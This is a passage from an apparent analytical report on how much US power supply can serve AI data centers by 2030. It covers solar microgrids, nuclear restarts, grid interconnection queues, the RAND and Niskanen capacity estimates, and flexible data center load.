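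The original study estimated that a large microgrid would take about two years. The researchers later wrote that a well-planned project could take 12 to 18 months if approvals went smoothly and developers did several steps in parallel. Nobody had yet built one at the scale they proposed. Crusoe, a data center company, and Redwood Materials, a battery recycler, opened a small version in Nevada in 2025 with 12 megawatts of power and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries. A 1 GW campus would be more than 80 times larger.

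Some costs have fallen since the study, and others have risen. BloombergNEF found that battery packs for stationary storage cost an average of $70 per kilowatt-hour worldwide in 2025, down 45% in a year. US buyers pay more for a complete system, partly because the tariff on Chinese grid batteries rose to 25% in January 2026. The government also put new duties on solar cells and panels from four Southeast Asian countries in 2025. A microgrid begun today would have to be running by the end of 2027 to earn the solar tax credit. If panels cost about $1 per watt installed, losing a 30% credit on 4 GW would add $1.2 billion to the cost. The price of a 16 GWh battery would have to fall by $75 per kilowatt-hour to offset that, which is possible but difficult with tariffs in place.

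### How far solar's speed helps

Supporters of solar argue that nothing else can grow as quickly. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, recommends pairing AI data centers with renewables, especially solar, and says gas turbines are sold out for more than six years. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025) compares solar panels and batteries to the mass-produced processors that transformed computing in the 1980s. Factories make panels and batteries in huge numbers, and crews can install them in stages. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* reports that small solar installations can use low-voltage transformers, which are easier to get than high-voltage ones.

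The build rates support this argument for total energy, but less well for power at all hours, which most data center operators want. SEIA's *Why America's AI Leaders are Pumping Billions into Solar + Storage* counts seven technology and data companies among the ten largest corporate solar buyers, but such purchases usually match a company's electricity use over a year. At night, its data centers run on other power plants. Because solar farms produce nothing at night, they have little accredited capacity in many regions. Batteries have somewhat more, and developers have started adding them to more solar farms. About 16% of the solar capacity opened in the first nine months of 2026 had batteries on site, and more than 30% of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 will have them, according to EIA's *The share of solar generation with co-located battery storage is increasing* (2026).

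An off-grid data center has the same problem. After several cloudy days, its gas generators may have to supply all its power, so a 1 GW campus could need close to 1 GW of them even if solar supplies 90% of its energy and saves most of the fuel. Solar still helps, because generators that rarely run can be cheap and inefficient, and piston engines will do where turbines are unavailable. A company that can pause its training runs for a few days each winter needs fewer generators. The microgrid researchers had such flexible data centers in mind, but a company serving users' requests can't pause as freely.

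### Three reactors that may return

Reopening a closed nuclear plant adds power at all hours, and the buildings, cooling water supply and power lines are mostly in place already. Three US restarts are under way. No US company had returned a reactor to service after starting to decommission it before these projects, so the owners and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, have had to work out the steps as they go.

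**Palisades, Michigan (about 800 megawatts).** The plant closed in May 2022, and Holtec, which had bought it to dismantle it, decided to reopen it. Two groups of rural electric cooperatives, Wolverine and Hoosier, will buy the power. No data center company has bought any, but the added supply helps the regional grid. The government offered a loan of up to $1.52 billion. Inspectors found widespread cracking in the tubes of the steam generators, which carry heat from the reactor to the turbine, and Holtec repaired the tubes with metal sleeves. The NRC approved the plant's return to operating status in summer 2025, which allowed Holtec to receive fuel. Holtec aimed to restart the plant by the end of that year. Nuclear capacity in EIA's count had not risen by September 30, 2026, so the restart was at least nine months late.

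**Crane, Pennsylvania (835 megawatts).** Crane is the new name for Three Mile Island Unit 1, which closed in 2019 because it was losing money. The 1979 accident happened in Unit 2, which will stay closed. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the power for 20 years. The owner, Constellation, expected to spend $1.6 billion on the restart, including work on the turbine, generator, main transformer and cooling systems, and received a $1 billion federal loan in 2025. Constellation needs the NRC's permission to operate the plant and is seeking to extend the license to 2054. It first planned to reopen Crane in 2028, then moved the date to 2027 after the regional grid operator offered a faster connection process. The plant was still closed at the end of September 2026.

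**Duane Arnold, Iowa (615 megawatts).** A windstorm wrecked the cooling towers in August 2020, a few months before the plant was due to close. Google signed a 25-year contract in October 2025 for most of the output, and a local cooperative will buy the rest. The owner, NextEra Energy, must rebuild the cooling towers, refurbish other equipment and persuade the NRC to restore the plant's authority to operate. NextEra aims to reopen it in early 2029, so the restart could slip by almost two years and still happen by the end of 2030.

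Together the three plants have 2.25 GW of capacity. If they run as reliably as the average US reactor, which ran at 90.8% of capacity in 2024, they will supply about 2 GW on average. Solar farms would need 8.8 GW of capacity to produce the same energy over a year, and developers currently build that much in about four months. Restarted reactors are valuable because they run through the night and the winter, but few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to reopen.

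### Running reactors and new ones

Owners can also increase the output of running reactors, which is called an uprate. Small increases come from measuring the reactor's heat more precisely, which lets operators run closer to the licensed limit. Larger increases, up to about 20%, can require new turbines, pumps and transformers. Every uprate needs NRC approval. Owners do most of the work while the reactor is shut down for refueling, every 18 to 24 months.

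In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to help the industry add 5 GW by 2030 by raising the output of existing reactors. Nuclear capacity rose by only 46 MW in the first 11 months of 2025, according to Electrek, and did not rise in the year to September 2026. The 433 MW of increases that the power company Vistra agreed to sell to Meta in January 2026 are due in the early 2030s. Adding 1 to 2 GW by the end of 2030 is therefore more realistic than adding 5 GW. Together with the restarts, that makes about 3 to 4 GW of additional nuclear capacity.

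New reactors will add very little power by 2030. The last two large ones, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about a decade to build, opened seven years late and cost more than $30 billion. Developers hope smaller designs will be quicker to build. TerraPower is building a 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming that could open around the end of 2030 if nothing goes wrong. Kairos Power plans a 50-megawatt plant in Tennessee, also for 2030, to supply the grid that serves Google's data centers. Even if both open on time, together they will add less than 0.4 GW.

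The largest nuclear deals add almost nothing to supply. In June 2025 Amazon agreed to buy up to 1.9 GW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, and Meta agreed to buy 1.1 GW from the Clinton plant in Illinois. Both plants were already running, so other customers will have to get that electricity elsewhere. A contract can preserve supply if the plant would otherwise close, which may be the case at Clinton, where a state subsidy ends in 2027 just as Meta's deal begins. Meta's deal adds only 30 MW of new capacity, through an uprate.

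## Connecting to the grid, and how much capacity is left at peak hours

A new power plant can't supply the grid until the local grid operator or utility connects it. Getting permission to connect now often takes longer than construction, and most developers who apply never build. An estimate for 2030 has to leave out the planned plants that are likely to drop out and count the rest by how much they produce when demand is highest, which for some is little.

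### From application to operation

A developer enters the interconnection queue by filing a request and paying a deposit. The grid operator's engineers simulate the grid with the new plant running to see which lines and substations it would overload. In a second study, they design the upgrades and estimate their cost. If the developer accepts its share of the cost, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement, and construction of the plant and the upgrades can go ahead. Transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers alone take two to three years to arrive, according to a Rystad Energy paper cited by Energy Central.

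Developers can withdraw at any stage. Many leave when they learn how much they must pay for upgrades, and others because they can't get a permit, a loan or a buyer for their power. One withdrawal can cause others, because the operator may have to repeat its studies and the remaining projects may have to pay the departing project's share of upgrades. Late withdrawals are the most disruptive. In 2024, more than a third of withdrawals came during or after the last study, according to *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's yearly count of the queues.

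The laboratory's July 2026 edition, summarized by the American Public Power Association, found 2,061 GW of plants and storage waiting to connect at the end of 2025, down from a peak of nearly 2,600 GW two years earlier. By the end of 2025, only 13% of the capacity that developers requested from 2000 to 2020 was running, and developers had withdrawn 75%. The median project took well over three years to get an agreement to connect and more than five to start operating. At that pace, a developer who applies today would open a plant in about 2032, so nearly all the grid-connected supply for 2030 must come from projects already in the queue.

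About 536 GW of the waiting capacity had a signed or draft interconnection agreement, but developers abandon more than 40% of projects even after signing. The queue has continued to shrink, though more slowly. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) counted 1,919 GW at the end of June, after developers added 224 GW and withdrew 245 GW in six months.

### What the reforms have changed

In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, ordered grid operators to study projects in groups and prioritize those ready to build. Developers must now pay larger deposits and control 90% of their site before they apply. Operators that finish studies late face fines.

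The change is most visible at PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 to clear its backlog, and its active queue fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, according to S&P Global. It then accepted 715 projects, with more than 200 GW of capacity, into its first reformed cycle. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) says the studies should take one to two years, so they would end between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Plants that opened across the country in 2024 had typically taken another 35 months to start operating after signing a grid connection agreement. Unless construction is faster for this group, much of it will miss 2030.

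PJM also has a temporary fast track for up to ten large projects a year, each over 250 MW. Ten projects would add only about 2.5 GW if each were near the minimum size, but 10 GW if each were 1 GW.

Texas connects plants faster because its grid operator, ERCOT, doesn't make them wait for upgrades elsewhere on the network. Instead, it orders plants to cut output when lines are full. ERCOT took an average of 23 months to reach a connection agreement, compared with about 36 for standard connections elsewhere, and 22% of the capacity requested there from 2000 to 2019 was running by the end of 2024, the highest share of any region. A bill described by the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee would require other grid operators to offer a similar service. The disadvantage is that a plant connected this way may be unable to deliver its power when a distant data center needs it.

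It is too early to know how much these reforms will help. The consultancy Grid Strategies reviewed seven regions in June for its *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* (2026), but did not give them new grades because the reforms' full effect was uncertain.

### The data center's own wait

A data center applies to its utility as a customer, in a separate process with its own delays. The utility checks whether its lines can carry the load, then builds a substation and sometimes new transmission. In Northern Virginia, data centers that need over 100 megawatts face a wait of seven years or more, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The wait has pushed developers toward on-site generation, and by May 2026 they had proposed more than 130 gigawatts of it, according to Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026).

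Federal rules for these customers were still unsettled in late 2026. On June 18, FERC ordered the regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or fix them. The order fell short of what the Trump administration wanted, Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. But one commissioner warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators didn't find their own, according to Howland (2026) in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*.

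PJM had planned to cut power to large customers during shortages if they hadn't arranged new generation to match their demand. In October, FERC rejected most of that plan, saying it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). PJM returned in November with a proposal to study large loads and new plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A joint study could avoid some grid upgrades by matching a campus with a nearby plant, but it wouldn't shorten construction of the rest.

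### Discounting the queue

To estimate usable supply from the queue, an analyst multiplies the queued capacity of each plant type by the share that developers have historically completed, then converts the result to accredited capacity using ratings such as PJM's. In its auction for the year starting June 2026, PJM credited nuclear plants with 95% of their nameplate capacity, coal with 83%, combined-cycle gas with 74%, simple-cycle gas with 60%, four-hour batteries with 50%, onshore wind with 41% and solar panels that follow the sun with 11%. Gas plants are marked down by a quarter or more because they break down and their fuel supply can freeze during winter storms, which is now when PJM is most likely to run short of power.

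The table starts with the national queue at the end of 2025 and applies PJM's ratings and the completion rates that Rand and colleagues found for requests from 2000 to 2019. The nuclear figure is a year older. The table uses the combined-cycle rating for gas. Rounding affects the totals.

| | Waiting | Completion rate | Likely to be built | PJM rating | Accredited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
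| Gas | 253 GW | 17% | 43 GW | 74% | 32 GW |
| Solar | 773 GW | 9% | 70 GW | 11% | 8 GW |
| Storage | 749 GW | 5% | 37 GW | 50% | 19 GW |
| Wind | 220 GW | 15% | 33 GW | 41% | 14 GW |
| Nuclear | 5 GW | 21% | 1 GW | 95% | 1 GW |
| Total | 2,000 GW | | 184 GW | | 73 GW |

Retirements reduce this total, and they also have to be converted to accredited capacity. Retiring 1 GW of coal removes 0.83 GW of accredited capacity, as much as 7.5 GW of new solar provides. If owners close 50 GW of coal plants by 2030, the accredited loss is 42 GW and the net gain falls to about 31 GW.

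Forecasts of power plant retirements vary widely. FERC projected 38 GW of coal and gas closures through 2028, according to Utility Dive, and McKinsey projected 50 to 75 GW by 2030. The Department of Energy's *Report on Evaluating U.S. Grid Reliability and Security* (2025) counted 104 GW of announced closures by 2030, but some of those plants may not close on schedule. Since May 2025 the department has used emergency orders to keep several old plants open, and rising power prices give other owners a reason to delay closing theirs.

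The completion rates are an even weaker part of the calculation. Few developers had built large batteries before 2020, so a 5% rate is a poor guide to the industry today. EIA expects 48 GW of new batteries and 71 GW of new solar in 2026 and 2027, which already exceeds the table's totals for both. If developers then add 25 GW of batteries a year and solar additions reach 175 GW by 2030, accredited capacity rises from 73 GW to about 127 GW before retirements. That is probably too high, because once batteries cover the first few hours of a shortage, additional ones have to last longer to help as much, and planners lower their rating.

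### Why RAND and Niskanen disagree

RAND, a research organization unconnected with Berkeley's Joseph Rand, is one of two groups that have published estimates made in roughly this way. It found plans for 151 GW of new grid-connected nameplate capacity by 2030 and 149 GW at customers' own sites. After adjusting for completion rates, retirements and reliability, it counted 33 GW from the grid and 49 GW from on-site plants, 82 GW in total, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026). Most of the planned grid additions are in Texas, and some other regions could lose capacity.

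Kenneth Sercy and Liza Reed of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, expect 118 GW to be available at peak (*The arithmetic of availability*, 2025). Gas and nuclear provide 37 GW, wind and solar 26 GW, and storage and hybrid plants (such as solar farms with batteries) 55 GW. Sercy and Reed started from the Berkeley queue data and historical completion rates, then added projects on approved fast tracks. They assumed that the 2025 tax law would moderately reduce clean energy construction, and adjusted each technology for its performance at peak.

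Sercy and Reed's estimate for grid-connected plants is 85 GW higher than RAND's (2025), and retirements seem to explain about half of the gap. Sercy and Reed describe no deduction for retirements. RAND estimated that delaying half of planned retirements would keep 22 GW available, which implies a full deduction of about 44 GW. The remaining 41 GW probably comes from differences in completion rates and in the credit given to storage. Raising RAND's completion rate by one percentage point for every technology adds 5 GW, so raising it by about eight points would close the rest of the gap. RAND's grid figure looks too low given how fast developers are now building batteries.

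RAND's on-site figure may be too high. RAND expects 49 GW from on-site plants alone after discounting, but the turbine count gave 39 GW of new gas capacity for data centers in the middle case, including plants on the grid. Fuel cells, engines and batteries could supply some of the difference.

Other customers will use part of any new supply. Sercy and Reed use 51 GW for growth in peak demand outside data centers from 2025 to 2030. Their range for total growth also includes a reserve margin of about 23%, which is spare capacity that planners keep for breakdowns and extreme weather. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) puts growth outside data centers at about 70 GW. The next table applies the same reserve margin to both figures.

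| | RAND, grid and on-site | Niskanen Center |
|---|---|---|
| New capacity at peak | 82 GW | 118 GW |
| Left after 51 GW of other growth, with reserve | 19 GW | 55 GW |
| Data center load this can serve | 15 GW | 45 GW |
| Data center load if other growth is 70 GW | None | 26 GW |

Some of that load will go to data centers that don't run AI. Based on Epoch AI's 2024 projection, these will need about 20 GW more capacity over these five years, or 10 GW of load at 50% utilization. That leaves AI with about 5 GW in RAND's case and 35 GW in Niskanen's, assuming other growth is 51 GW. At EPRI's 70% utilization, 35 GW of load would support 50 GW of AI capacity, enough to bring the US total past 50 GW but not to 100 GW. Subtracting RAND's 44 GW of retirements from Niskanen's supply would remove nearly all of it.

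Both estimates leave out unused capacity in existing plants, which McKinsey puts at 40 GW. They also start in 2025, so some of the new supply is already running. The solar farms and batteries that opened that year provide about 10 GW at PJM's ratings.

Policy changes could raise the totals. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that reforms could make 92 to 297 GW available by 2030. The largest share, 65 to 130 GW, would come from faster interconnection, especially by letting new plants use spare connection rights at existing ones. For example, a solar farm that rarely uses its full grid connection could add batteries to the same connection without a full new study. Another 11 to 106 GW would come from backup generators and other on-site power that data centers could use in emergencies. RAND reached the total by adding up four groups of reforms, though it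 says they depend on each other. The upper end is out of reach because only four years remain and few of the reforms are in place.

### Running existing plants for more hours

On July 29, 2025, electricity demand in the lower 48 states reached a record 760 GW. Average demand that year was about 480 GW, so for most of the year a large part of the power plant fleet was idle or running below capacity.

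In Rhodium Group's high-demand scenario, data centers use 14% of US electricity in 2030 instead of 10%. Little new supply arrives by then, so existing coal and gas plants run more, and Carter and colleagues found that they would cover 55 to 85% of the additional demand. The model takes the turbine shortage and the connection backlog as inputs, so it shows where the energy would come from if these limits hold, not whether they are real. Higher demand leads to many more new plants only after 2030, and these are mostly solar and wind or mostly gas, depending on prices.

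A flexible load cuts its use in the few dozen hours a year when existing plants have no output to spare. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (February 2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much flexible load the grid could take. They used nine years of hourly demand data for 22 grid regions, covering about 95% of the US peak, and treated each region's highest past summer and winter peaks as a ceiling on demand. They then added a constant new load to every hour and increased it until staying under the ceiling required cutting 0.25% of the energy the new load would otherwise use.

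The regions had room for 76 GW of new load, a tenth of the national peak, if that load cut its annual energy use by 0.25%. Cuts of 0.5% made room for 98 GW, and cuts of 1% for 126 GW. A 0.25% cut equals the energy used in 22 hours at full power. Because most cuts are partial, the new load would have to reduce its use in about 85 hours a year, by a quarter on average.

This costs an AI company little. The roughly $18 billion of chips in a 1 GW data center depreciate by about $10 million a day, so leaving them idle for the equivalent of 22 hours a year costs $9 million, less than opening one day late. Many campuses could also keep computing on batteries or backup generators, where air permits allow it.

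The 76 GW figure is still closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The Duke study did not account for transmission limits within each region, so a campus behind an overloaded line might not benefit from the spare capacity. The study also measured that capacity using past peak demand and existing power plants. If plant retirements and other demand growth outpace new supply, as in RAND's estimate, they would use up the same capacity. Plant owners also do much of their maintenance in spring and autumn, when demand is low, and constant new load would make that work harder to schedule.

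Data center operators are reluctant to cut their power use because their customers expect service nearly 100% of the time, and companies that rent out computing often can't decide when a tenant's work stops. Badly coordinated cuts can also harm the grid. In July 2024, a voltage disturbance in Northern Virginia made 60 data centers disconnect at once, leaving grid operators with 1,500 megawatts too much power.

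Trials so far have been small. In Phoenix in 2025, the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips by 25% for three hours while keeping its most urgent jobs running. At 1,700 watts per chip, that cluster would draw less than half a megawatt.

Rules for interrupting large customers' power have advanced further than trials, though unevenly. A 2025 Texas law requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to install equipment that lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. In an early test of the law, Texas regulators approved a 260-megawatt AI data center beside a wind farm on condition that it can cut its demand within 30 minutes, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More*. FERC has also approved a service for large customers who accept interruptions in the central US grid region run by the Southwest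 Power Pool, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*.

In *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, Savalia (2026) expects FERC's June orders to give flexible customers faster connections. That seems likely for customers who volunteer to cut their power use. PJM's October defeat suggests that compulsory cuts will be harder to impose, and a company that already has a firm connection has little reason to give it up.
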